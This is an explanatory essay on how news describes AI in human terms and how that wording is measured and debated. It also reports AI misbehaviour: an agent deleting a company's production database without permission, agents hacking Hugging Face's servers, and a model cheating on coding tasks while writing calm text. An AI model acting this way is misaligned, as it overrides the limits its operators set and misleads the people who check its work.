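# Human-like language in news about AI safety: how it is measured, whether it changes what people fear, and whether it is accurate

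## The dispute over human words for AI

Anthropomorphic language describes non-human things with words normally used for people. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it when they report that a system "lies", "wants" something or has "gone rogue". Critics in universities, advocacy groups and the press say such words mislead the public, especially in news about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Defenders, including some people who build the systems, say human words are often the plainest way to describe a real danger. The dispute is about how common the language is, whether it changes what readers believe, and whether it is accurate.

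In April 2026, PocketOS, an American software company, lost its production database, the live data its product ran on, in nine seconds. Two accounts of the loss used the kind of language in dispute. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* ended with "goes rogue". Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, titled his post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and wrote that the agent had produced a "written confession" listing the safety rules it had violated.

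The same event can be described without most of the human words. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The software encountered a credential mismatch (login details that did not agree) and sent a command to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted the data. The volume held the live data and the recent backups. The command used an access token, a kind of digital key, that PocketOS had not realised allowed deletions. The data was eventually recovered. These details are from The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, which advised readers to treat them with caution because some came from the chatbot's own report.

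The first version may lead readers to picture a machine that rebelled and then confessed. The second is more likely to make them picture a poorly secured account and question Cursor, Railway and PocketOS. Despite its dramatic title, Crane's post also blames "systemic failures" at two vendors. According to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane called such failures inevitable as long as AI firms connect agents to public-facing infrastructure without checking that the connections are safe.

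### Doing words and thinking words

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphic language as language that attributes human capabilities and characteristics to a non-human entity. The two layers of such language are agentive wording, which makes the AI system the doer of an action, whether or not it mentions a mind ("the AI sent the email"), and mental verbs, which name a mental state or act, such as "know", "want" or "decide".

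Agentive wording and mental verbs can each occur without the other. "The agent deleted the database" is agentive but has no mental verb. "The company switched off the model, which wanted to keep running" has a mental verb, but only the company acts. "The agent decided to delete the database" has both. The distinction matters because agentive wording commits a writer to much less than a mental verb does. People say that a storm destroyed a bridge without supposing that the storm intended to.

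The line between words for actions and words for minds is not sharp. "Confess" and "lie" name actions, but a confession takes some awareness of guilt and a lie takes an intention to deceive, so both verbs imply a mind. Even "say" may imply one slightly. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The verb makes ChatGPT the grammatical agent, which can lead readers to see it as a speaker with intentions. They grant that grammar may only strengthen the habit of seeing minds, not cause it.

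Some words that sound human are old technical terms. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recounts that in early AI research, an "agent" was a system that selects actions in an environment to do well on some measure, and "memory" was stored data. Engineers can use both words without implying a mind. Problems arise when marketers and legislators adopt them and their audiences hear the everyday meaning.

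### The systems, and why people see minds in them

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, and it is the core of today's chatbots. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes the training in stages: during pretraining the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of mostly human writing, and during post-training developers teach it to play a character, typically a helpful assistant. An AI agent is a language model with tools attached, such as email or a command line, so that its output has effects. At PocketOS, for example, the text Cursor produced was a command. A test scenario is an invented situation that researchers use to see what a model does. In one of Anthropic's, the model plays an email assistant at a company and reads that another system will soon replace it.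 Readers need to know that the company and its employees are fictional before drawing conclusions from the result.

People saw minds in things long before AI existed. In *Psychological Review* in 2007, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that three factors affect how readily people do this. The first is knowledge. People know human beings best, so they apply that knowledge to other things whenever it comes to mind and seems to fit. A voice or a pair of eyes can be enough to trigger this, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. The second is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested this factor in five studies and found that people anthropomorphised more when they had a stronger need to make sense of something, for instance because it seemed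 unpredictable. The third is loneliness, because people who lack connection to others more readily find company in things.

The first factor applies more strongly to language models than to any earlier machine, because until now only people could converse fluently. Users credited even ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, with understanding and empathy, a reaction researchers still call the ELIZA effect. The second factor is particularly relevant to safety news, which is mostly about systems doing what nobody expected. If the theory carries over, readers and reporters will be most inclined to use human words where the behaviour is least understood. Neither factor shows whether this inclination is wrong, and Freire and colleagues add that attributing psychology to an AI system is not necessarily mistaken.

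### What critics expect the words to do

Some critics expect human words for AI to make people too afraid of it. Leif Weatherby, writing in the New York Times (*These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, 2026), traces a "drumbeat of fear and panic" about out-of-control AI to a misleading way of thinking that starts among AI researchers and spreads to headlines and policy. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, Davis similarly tells journalists that human terms can exaggerate the threats people perceive. This is a prediction about what psychologists call risk perception, which is how likely and how severe a person judges a danger to be.

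Others expect human words to make people trust AI too much. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the American privacy advocacy group EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) worry that users who believe a chatbot is self-aware will weigh its output as if it came from a person with empathy and a sense of responsibility. In one of their cases, a mother told ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong in conversations during which her son became delusional, and it produced long, self-critical answers. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue that these answers were text in the style of an error analysis, not evidence of reflection. If they are right, Crane's "written confession" deserves the same suspicion. Its list of broken rules may be correct, but server logs would be better evidence.

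Brookings also warns of over-trust, but the causal evidence it describes is mostly about product design, such as realistic voices, named personas and emotional replies. A newspaper's choice of verb is a much weaker stimulus than a machine that converses with its user, so these findings may not apply to news coverage.

The remaining prediction is that human-like language shifts blame from companies to their products. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* argues that when a car's brakes fail, people investigate the manufacturer and nobody prints the headline "Toyota Camry apologizes for crash", but when a chatbot fails, the coverage blames the product and loses sight of the company. Brookings finds the same problem in policy documents, where "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between a system's output and an institution's decision to act on it. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to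 talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, therefore advise writers to assign agency to the people who use systems and never to the systems.

Critics predict that human-like language will make people both fear AI more and trust it more, and Williams and Tobin-Miyaji complain of both effects in a single essay. Although fear and trust look like opposites, both may come from an inflated idea of what the machine can do, and a person may dread AI in general while taking a chatbot's medical advice. But if either more fear or more trust would support the critics, almost any shift in opinion counts in their favour unless researchers say beforehand which belief should change and in which direction. Hou and colleagues call the premise behind both predictions, that people perceive AI differently when writers describe it in human terms, "largely unexamined".

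The PocketOS example can't show whether wording alone changes readers' beliefs, because the two versions above also differ in their facts. Only the second mentions the token. If the first version frightened readers more, the cause could be "goes rogue" or the missing token. A wording effect is a change in readers' beliefs caused by how something is said while the facts reported stay the same. A content effect is a change caused by what readers are told. To isolate wording, Hou and colleagues wrote matched passages. In one version, nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". They also gave a separate group articles about catastrophic risks from AI to see whether content could change opinions in one sitting.

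### The case for human words

Defenders of human-like wording argue that neutral wording can also mislead, by making a dangerous system sound inert. The argument became heated in August 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as the rise and fall of "civilizations" of agents. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) points out that neither of the two investigation reports behind his post uses that word. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) collects the reactions. The consciousness researcher Anil Seth called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of a parallel danger, "insufficient anthropomorphism", in which people who think of these systems only as tools will imagine them more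 passive and less intelligent than they are.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke argues that thinking of agents as human-like helps predict their behaviour. During the hack, some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, some planned while others carried out the plans, and some argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke argues that this would not have surprised anyone who expected roughly human behaviour, while anyone who thought only of algorithms would need a new explanation for each behaviour. Much of the list was compiled after the event, when it is easy to find an explanation that fits, though Goedecke adds that people who thought of AI as human-like were predicting coordinated agents as early as 2009. Goedecke also rejects the argument about blame, because if a group of overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, everyone would call them human and still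 hold OpenAI responsible.

Anthropic bases its argument on measurements inside a model. Its researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with the concept of desperation. When they artificially strengthened that pattern, the model cheated more often on programming tasks it could not properly complete, sometimes while writing calm, methodical text. "Desperate" here refers to something researchers can measure, and a writer who avoids the word on principle may leave out the cause of the cheating. Anthropic says the result does not show that the model feels anything. Anthropic also sells the model, and both EPIC and Brookings note that AI companies profit when their products seem capable and autonomous. EPIC has a stake too, because it is promoting a bill that would make developers liable for harm done by chatbots.

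Human words for AI can also give false reassurance. The essay *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* favours the comparison with people because everyone already knows that people can be deceptive, unpredictable and dangerous in proportion to their abilities. It concedes that most people also have social instincts which an AI system may lack, so a reader who thinks of AI as like a person may conclude that it is mostly harmless. The effect also depends on the reader, since a word that helps a specialist predict a system may give a newspaper reader the wrong idea. In Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen largely sides with the defenders of human words, though he puts the chance that AI is sentient at close to zero. He still urges great care with the less informed public.

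### A test of accuracy

Whether a word is accurate therefore depends on what it leads people to believe. A word misleads if it leads readers to a false belief about any of the following:

1. what the system did;
2. whether it happened in a test or in the world;
3. what such systems will do next;
4. who is responsible;
5. whether the system has feelings or awareness.

Only the last of these involves the old question of whether machines have minds. Blanket rules also tend to start there, such as the Associated Press's reminder to journalists that AI systems do not think or want, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI can't really "go rogue"* (2026). Reporters can check the other four. Feeling and awareness also need to be separated from competence. Freire and colleagues report that psychologists divide the capacities people attribute to a mind into agency (planning, self-control, communication)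 and experience (pain, pleasure, consciousness), and a reader can credit a system with agency without crediting it with experience.

The PocketOS headlines do unevenly on this test. Both did well on what happened and where, because they made clear that software had deleted a real company's data. Tom's Hardware did better on responsibility than the critics would predict, because its headline named Anthropic and the line beneath it reported that the founder also blamed Railway. "Goes rogue" is weaker on what comes next, because it leads readers to expect a continuing revolt. It is more likely that another agent will take a destructive shortcut using a token that grants too much access. "Confessed" does worst, because it hints at remorse and makes a machine-written explanation seem authoritative when nobody had checked it against other records.

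Neutral wording should be checked against the same five questions, and it can fail them. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji recommend "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" over "The chatbot changed its mind", and for a chatbot this loses little. The equivalent for an agent would be something like "a command issued under a valid token removed the volume". This accurately describes what happened at PocketOS, but a reader could easily conclude that an employee typed the command. According to Crane, nobody at the company had given permission for the deletion, which is why the event is a matter of AI safety.

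## How much human-like language AI news contains

Researchers have counted human-like wording in collections of AI news articles larger than the set of PocketOS headlines, and found rates from 0.8% to 88%. Most of that spread comes from which words they count as human-like and whether they count sentences or whole articles.

### Mental verbs in 20 billion words of news

The simplest method is to search a large body of text for mental verbs next to a name for the technology. Jeanine Aune and Jo Mackiewicz of Iowa State University did this with Matthew Baker and Jordan Smith in a study published in November 2025. They searched News on the Web, a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries, for verbs such as "needs", "learns", "means" and "understands" paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT". Earlier research and opinion pieces had led them to expect many pairs, but *Iowa State University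 researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026) reports that they found comparatively few.

Many of the pairs they did find were harmless in context. "Need" implies no mind when it expresses a requirement, as in "AI needs a lot of electricity" or "the roof needs new tiles", or a duty that falls on legislators, as in "AI needs tighter regulation". "AI means fewer jobs for translators" describes a consequence. Mackiewicz adds that some readers will take "learns" as a comparison with human learning and others as a technical term. Mackiewicz therefore thinks fixed lists of permitted and forbidden words are a mistake, and would rather writers consider their readers.

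The search could only find verbs paired with those two names, so it would have missed sentences about "Claude" or "the chatbot". Because it looked for verbs of thinking, it would also have missed borderline words such as "lie" and "confess". The study is good evidence that "AI thinks" and similar phrases are uncommon in the news, but weak evidence about other kinds of human-like language.

News also seems to use less human-like language about AI than social media does. *Tracing the Humanisation of AI*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University (de Haan, 2025), compared 23,000 news articles with 3.4 million tweets from 2020 to 2024. The tweets had markedly more language that attributed human-like autonomy, thought or emotion to ChatGPT. Mackiewicz suggests this is likely because journalists work with style guides and editors, while most people on social media don't.

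### Agentive sentences and mental ones

Aune and colleagues counted only mental verbs. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, also counted agentive wording, and they counted the two separately. They collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets, mostly in Europe, Asia and North America. They searched these for articles mainly about language models, which left 1,631, and then used a parser, a program that analyzes grammar, to find 2,188 sentences with a language model as the subject. Human coders decided whether each sentence presented the model as an agent, and used a dictionary of mind-related words to identify sentences that credited it with mental abilities.

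The coders agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 for agentive wording and 0.78 for mental wording (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Of the 1,631 articles, 742 (45.5%) contained agentive wording, which makes a language model the doer of something, and 144 (8.8%) contained mental wording. About four in five articles with agentive wording therefore had no mental wording. Nguyen and Wischnewski detected no sentences that credited a model with feelings or experiences. A sample of this size should have contained some examples if journalists often wrote about chatbots as though they could suffer or enjoy things.

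The lowest published rate, 0.8%, comes from dividing the same 144 articles by all 18,032. The researchers looked for mental wording only in the 1,631 articles about language models. The other 16,401 may also contain some, so the true rate is at least 0.8%.

The New York Times, The Straits Times and the news agency AFP used mental wording disproportionately often, but its use did not differ significantly between regions. House style may influence this wording more than national culture does.

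### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, counted news sentences in which AI had a role such as thinker or speaker. Those two roles are among the four classes of human-like description in a taxonomy by Inie, Zukerman, Bender and a colleague. To find the roles, they used a program that assigns frames, which linguists define as templates for kinds of situations, with a role for each participant. A warning, for instance, has a speaker and a topic. They ran the program on 49,120 sentences about AI from 5,846 articles on 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and the six months after.

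Before the launch, 190 sentences (3.22%) qualified, compared with 1,011 (2.33%) afterwards. The share fell even though the number rose fivefold, because AI coverage grew even faster, from an average of 132 articles a month to 842. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a tenfold rise in attention in their abstract, but these averages show a rise of about sixfold. They point out that people who read only AI news became less likely to meet such language, while general news readers became far more likely to.

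Part of the fall reflects a tabloid trend from 2022, when image generators were new and tabloids ran many articles along the lines of "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50, 60, and 70". Sentences like this made up more than a fifth of the earlier human-like sentences, but well under a tenth of a sample of the later ones. The search method may explain more of the fall. It matched the word "AI" with at most a few characters on either side, so it did not count "ChatGPT wrote". If journalists switched from "AI" to "ChatGPT", the figures would fall even if the language stayed just as human-like.

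Two coders also judged how strongly human-like the language was in all 190 of the earlier sentences and 200 of the later ones. They agreed on 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the coders' training, since the coder with a background in computer science more often saw an established technical term, or nothing human-like at all, where the social scientist saw a comparison with people.

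### Reading every claim

The highest rate, 88%, comes from a study in which people read whole articles. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, collected 49 articles from BBC News, The New York Times and The Register, a technology news site, in May and June 2023. Three science and engineering students labelled every sentence that made a claim, with two working separately on each article. An academic then reviewed their labels and settled disagreements.

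Human-like language was graded as "ambiguous" or "explicit". An expert reads ambiguous wording, such as "the model learnt the class labels", as a metaphor, but a novice may take it literally. Explicit wording includes "understands", "knows", "says" and "writes".

The labels can be added up by article or by sentence:

- 43 of the 49 articles (88%) had at least one human-like claim of either grade, and 23 (47%) had at least one explicit one.
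- Of the 756 claims in those articles, 185 (24.5%) were human-like and 55 (7.3%) were explicitly so.

Shardlow and colleagues chose not to calculate an agreement score because they regard the judgement as subjective and wanted the labels to reflect more than one reader's view. That is reasonable, but without a score, readers cannot tell how closely another team would reproduce the 88%. The sample is also only 49 articles, so even if they were drawn at random from their outlets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%.

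The same students labelled 601 abstracts, the short summaries at the top of research papers, from a leading conference on language technology. About 64% of the abstracts had some human-like language, according to the detailed counts (the paper's own summary gives 74%), a much smaller share than for news articles. But news articles make more claims, about 15 each against six, so they have more chances to include a human-like one. The share of claims with human-like language was almost the same, at 22.7% in abstracts and 24.5% in news. Explicitly human-like wording was more common in news, where it made up 7.3% of claims, compared with 2.9% in abstracts.

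### Why 88% and 8.8% can both be right

Two per-article rates of human-like language in AI news, 88% and 8.8%, are both correct but measure different things. People who think the press is full of such language can cite the first, while those who think critics exaggerate can cite the second.

| Study | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shardlow and colleagues | Any human-like claim | 49 articles | 88% |
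| Shardlow and colleagues | An explicit claim | 49 articles | 47% |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | Agentive wording | 1,631 articles on language models | 45.5% |
| Shardlow and colleagues | Any human-like claim | 756 claims | 24.5% |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | Mental wording | 1,631 articles on language models | 8.8% |
| Shardlow and colleagues | An explicit claim | 756 claims | 7.3% |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | AI as thinker or speaker | Sentences about AI, before and after ChatGPT | 3.2%, then 2.3% |

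The students' labels alone, all for the same articles, produce almost the whole range of rates. Dropping the ambiguous cases lowers the rate from 88% to 47%, and then counting claims instead of articles lowers it to 7.3%.

A moderate rate per claim produces a high rate per article because one human-like phrase is enough to count the whole article as human-like. Suppose that 24.5% of claims are human-like and that they are spread randomly across articles. An article with 15 claims would then have about a 1.5% chance (0.755^15) of containing none, so more than 98% of such articles would contain at least one. The real figure is lower, at 88%, because human-like claims cluster in some articles and are absent from others.

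The remaining gap, between 47% and 8.8%, is between two rates per article for fairly strong wording, but the studies define that wording differently. An article whose only human-like phrase was "ChatGPT wrote a poem" would be explicit under the students' guidelines. Nguyen and Wischnewski would call it agentive, and would count it as mental only if their dictionary of mind words contained "write". The students also judged more text, about 15 claims per article, while Nguyen and Wischnewski judged only sentences with a language model as the grammatical subject, an average of 1.3 per article. They would therefore miss a phrase such as "users taught it to understand sarcasm". Finally, 49 articles from two months of 2023 may not be typical of three years of news from 15 outlets.

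The 8.8% figure is more relevant to the claim that journalists give AI systems minds, though it is probably somewhat low. The 88% figure better reflects how many articles contain anything a novice might take too literally.

### Scoring sentences by pronoun

Word lists miss whatever their makers did not think of, and human coders are slow. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) tried to do without both in *ANTHROSCORE*, which started the automatic scoring of human-like language about AI. Their method relies on the fact that English speakers use "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things. If someone hides an AI system's name in a sentence, and the remaining words make "she" more likely than "it" to fill the gap, the sentence describes the system the way English normally describes a person.

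The calculation has four steps:

1. Find each sentence that mentions the system, and replace the name with a blank.
2. Give the sentence to a language model whose training consisted of guessing missing words (Cheng and colleagues used one called RoBERTa). Add up the probabilities it assigns to "he", "she", "him" and "her". Do the same for "it" and "its".
3. Divide the human total by the non-human total and take the natural logarithm.
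4. Average the results over all the sentences.

In symbols, the score *A* of a sentence is:

*A* = ln (*P*(human pronoun) / *P*(non-human pronoun))

A score of 0 means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. A score of 1 means a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as a non-human one, and −1 means the reverse.

A text's average score can hide a few strongly human-like phrases in a lot of plain text, as two sentences with invented probabilities show. "The chatbot apologised to the customer" becomes "____ apologised to the customer". If the model gives the human pronouns a total probability of 0.60 and the non-human ones 0.03, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is 3.0. "The company installed the chatbot in March" becomes "The company installed ____ in March". If the human pronouns get 0.01 and the non-human ones 0.40, the ratio is 0.025 and the logarithm is −3.7. A text made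 up of these two sentences would score about −0.35, slightly on the non-human side of neutral, even though its first sentence is strongly human-like.

To check the scores, two of the researchers marked 400 sentences for whether they implied emotion, thought or a human-like ability to act, without seeing the program's scores. On the 300 sentences drawn at random, their agreement was at first only 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.87 after they discussed their differences and marked the sentences again. The sentences they judged human-like were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. AnthroScore therefore measures something that two trained people can also see once they have agreed on a definition. This does not show whether newspaper readers would pick out the same sentences, and Cheng and colleagues say that other contexts may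 need further checks.

They applied the score to about 600,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023, and to 13,719 headlines, with their opening lines, from news articles that cited those papers. Headlines scored higher than abstracts overall, within each of the ten largest subject areas, and when the comparison included only papers cited in the news. Typical verbs in the high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool".

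Some of this gap probably comes from the way scientists write abstracts. Low-scoring sentences in abstracts typically use verbs such as "propose", "present" and "develop", as in "we propose a model", where the researchers are the agents and the model is their product. Headline writers rarely need such sentences. Over the 15 years, scores rose in the papers but not significantly in the headlines. The headline result and the falling share that Ryazanov and colleagues found give little support to the common belief that AI news is using more human-like language per sentence, though the amount of AI news has clearly grown.

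In *AnthroSet*, Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025) later tested AnthroScore on 600 sentences from research abstracts, most of them chosen for their potentially human-like wording. It almost never wrongly labelled a phrase as human-like, but it missed most of the phrases that were. The main reason is that AnthroScore blanks out the whole phrase containing the system's name, so in "conscious AI systems" it hides the word "conscious" too. It recognised about 11% of phrases that gave AI a human role, such as "the AI coach", and 2% of phrases such as "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities". The test was strict because it counted every score between −1 and 1 as a miss, but an older method trained on nineteenth-century writing about machines did better on every type of phrase. Shardlow and colleagues also compared AnthroScore with their students' labels for research abstracts and found a correlation of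 only 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match.

So a high AnthroScore is decent evidence of human-like wording, but a low score doesn't reliably rule it out. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AnthroScore on 21,773 items of public discussion of language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024. These included 2,254 news articles, as well as press releases, Reddit posts, and YouTube and TikTok videos. In every channel the middle half of the scores lay below zero, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that human-like portrayal was low to neutral overall. TikTok and Reddit had the widest range, with some extremely human-like descriptions, which fits de Haan's comparison of newspapers and Twitter. The low scores elsewhere may partly reflect the adjectives and nouns that AnthroScore blanks out. High scores may also mislead, since one of the highest-scoring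 verbs was "arrive", which can simply describe a product reaching the market.

In another Utrecht thesis, *When Algorithms 'Think'*, Verwilghen (2025) used a parser on 8,062 news articles and AnthroScore on 1,000 sentences from 919 articles, and sorted the results into established, behavioural, cognitive, emotional and social forms of human-like language. The parser found active sentences in which AI does things. AnthroScore was better at finding subtle and metaphorical cases, so a study that uses only one method is likely to undercount human-like language.

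### Quotations, insults and denials

Every method so far counts words, but the same word can be used for opposite purposes, and the journalist may not have chosen it. Ryazanov and colleagues found that reports of what somebody said or wrote made up a larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's launch, mainly, they think, because articles quoted more experts and press releases. When a newspaper quotes a chief executive who says that a model "understands" its users, readers still see the word, but a newsroom ban on such words would not remove it. None of the news studies gives separate rates for quotations. Hou and colleagues used a language model to flag human-like language in their study, and told it to include quoted phrases but mark them as quotations.

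Writers can also use mental words to criticize. Some of the articles in Nguyen and Wischnewski's collection called chatbots "bullshitters", a word that implies a mind, to attack inflated claims about the technology. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that other articles repeated company talking points uncritically, and that others used human words as ordinary shorthand. All three uses count toward the total amount of human-like language.

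A sentence can get a high AnthroScore even when it denies that models are human-like. One such news sentence begins "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes", which reads like a complaint about a person when the name is hidden. Denials of this kind are fairly rare. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that about 6% of sentences with a language model as subject contained a negation that denied it agency. A sentence can also get a low score while comparing models to humans. One about DeepMind's pioneering work on models that can mimic human cognition scored low because it presents the models as something DeepMind makes.

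Counting human-like phrases also doesn't show whether they are accurate. Shardlow and colleagues give an example from an online news story in which a person asks whether a system is a robot, and "the system lied and said it was a person with a visual impairment". A coder can label "lied" as human-like without knowing anything about the event. Deciding whether the word misleads requires knowing what the system was doing when it produced the false answer, and what instructions it had. The label "explicit" already implies that a phrase is inaccurate. In a follow-up, *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) define it as language that is "unambiguously and erroneously used" to claim human capabilities. Since "writes" is one of their examples, anybody who thinks ChatGPT does write will dispute some of the 7.3%.

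Finally, none of these studies included readers. A single "goes rogue" in a headline may leave a stronger impression than ten uses of "learns" further down, or it may leave none, but a frequency table gives each phrase the same weight.

### Safety news and the years since 2024

Nobody appears to have counted human-like language in news stories about AI safety, or in the coverage from 2026. The collections described here cover AI in general, language models, or language models in health. News on the Web may include stories from 2025, but the other news collections with known dates end in December 2024 or earlier, before most of the incidents that made the dispute heated.

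The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Ryazanov and colleagues, who also studied how news describes danger. They drew 400 sentences that mentioned risk, crime, weapons or similar subjects, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after. Their two coders judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the earlier sentences, and in 64% and 67.5% of the later ones. News about AI thus became much more alarming while the share of human-like sentences fell, so alarming coverage evidently does not need human-like words. However, the researchers did not check whether the alarming sentences were also the human-like ones. Much of the new danger was also fraud and other abuse by people, which gives a writer no reason to describe the software as if it had a mind.

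A story like the one about PocketOS is different, because the software itself does the damage. Waytz and colleagues' findings on unpredictability suggest that such stories should contain more human-like language than AI news in general. The follow-up by Shardlow and colleagues offers weak evidence for this. In the 49 news articles, "to kill" and "and destroy" were among the phrases most closely associated with human-like sentences, which Shardlow and colleagues take as a sign of sensational reporting. But "to kill" occurred three times and "and destroy" twice, so a single story could account for all five occurrences.

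Existing tools would also need changes before they could measure human-like language in safety news. The Tom's Hardware headline about a "Claude-powered AI coding agent" that "goes rogue" contains no verb of thinking, so Aune and colleagues' search would miss it. Ryazanov and colleagues' pattern matches "AI" only when the words around it are very short, so it would miss this phrase too. Cheng and colleagues' lists of names include neither "agent" nor "Claude". Nguyen and Wischnewski did include articles about Claude, and their coders might have caught the headline, though probably only as agentive wording. The students who read every claim for Shardlow and colleagues would have been the most likely to mark "goes rogue" as human-like, but they each spent about 100 hours on a collection with only 49 news articles.

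## Experiments on grammar, blame and the severity of threats

The expectation that human-like wording changes how readers judge AI comes largely from experiments about people, accidents and diseases. English speakers tend to blame a person more when that person is the subject of the sentence, and some threats seem worse when they are the subject. The few similar experiments about AI have produced weaker and less consistent results.

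### "She toppled the candle"

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a short story about a restaurant fire. A diner called Mrs. Smith gets up to leave, her napkin lands on a candle, and the fire spreads to the tablecloth and the carpet. In one version "she toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". They use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. In both, Mrs. Smith was reaching for the napkin at the time, so any reader can work out that she caused the fire.

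The grammatical difference is between transitive verbs, which have an object ("she toppled the candle"), and intransitive verbs, which do not ("the candle toppled"). The passive voice ("the candle was toppled") implies that somebody toppled the candle, which the intransitive leaves open.

Students who read the transitive version blamed Mrs. Smith more (4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7) than those who read the other version (4.01). They also thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 on average compared with $689. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

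In a second experiment, Fausey and Boroditsky told 179 students how much an independent panel had blamed Mrs. Smith. The panel's verdict affected payments far more than the grammar did. The average payment rose from $426 when the panel blamed her very little to $974 when it blamed her a lot. The transitive version still added about $153 overall, even though the students already knew the panel's verdict.

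The third experiment used a real event that nearly all of its 589 online participants had heard of. At the end of the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast. Participants divided the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Those who read that he "tore part of the bodice" gave Timberlake 38.8% of the blame, while those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30.5%. The difference remained when participants watched a video of the event, whether before or after reading.

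All of the extra blame came from the share that participants assigned to chance, which was 42.9% without the transitive wording and 33.9% with it. Jackson's share did not change significantly, and neither did the fines participants would have given Jackson and the broadcaster, CBS. Making one party the doer increased that party's blame without reducing anyone else's, which bears on the critics' prediction that human-like wording shifts blame from AI companies to their products.

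Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant experiments after registering their plans. They got the original results again with English speakers in the United States. Among Croatian students, the first experiment produced a smaller effect on blame and none on payment, and the second produced no effect. Posavec (2023), in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, a Croatian master's thesis, tested 13 accidents with 462 people. The wording affected blame in four and punishment in none. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce four, but the result suggests that the effect depends heavily on the story. The effect seems reliable for the restaurant fire in English, and Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus ‘the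 Napkin Ignited'*, also found it among undergraduates.

One explanation is that grammar changes the scene readers imagine. Another is that readers treat the writer's choice of words as evidence. Somebody who writes "she toppled the candle" may have thought that Mrs. Smith was careless, and readers may pick up on that. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports the second explanation. In its experiment, people watched an event and described it. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use transitive verbs, so a reader who takes the verb as a clue to what the writer believed will often be right.

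Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Cases ended in a guilty verdict 77% of the time when their records contained "burned it" and 57% of the time when they contained "it burned". It is hard to tell whether the wording influenced the courts or people said "burned it" more often when the defendant was guilty.

None of these experiments can show which wording misleads. There is no correct amount for Mrs. Smith to pay, so the students who said she should pay $935 were not necessarily less accurate than those who said $689.

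### Viruses that prey on people

Researchers in health communication study a related choice called linguistic agency assignment. Zhang, Jia and McGlone (2022), in *Communicating Antibiotic Resistance via Linguistic Agency Assignment*, define it as ascribing action or change to one or more of the entities involved in an event. For example, a writer can make a virus the doer by saying that it infects people, or describe the same infection by saying that people catch the virus.

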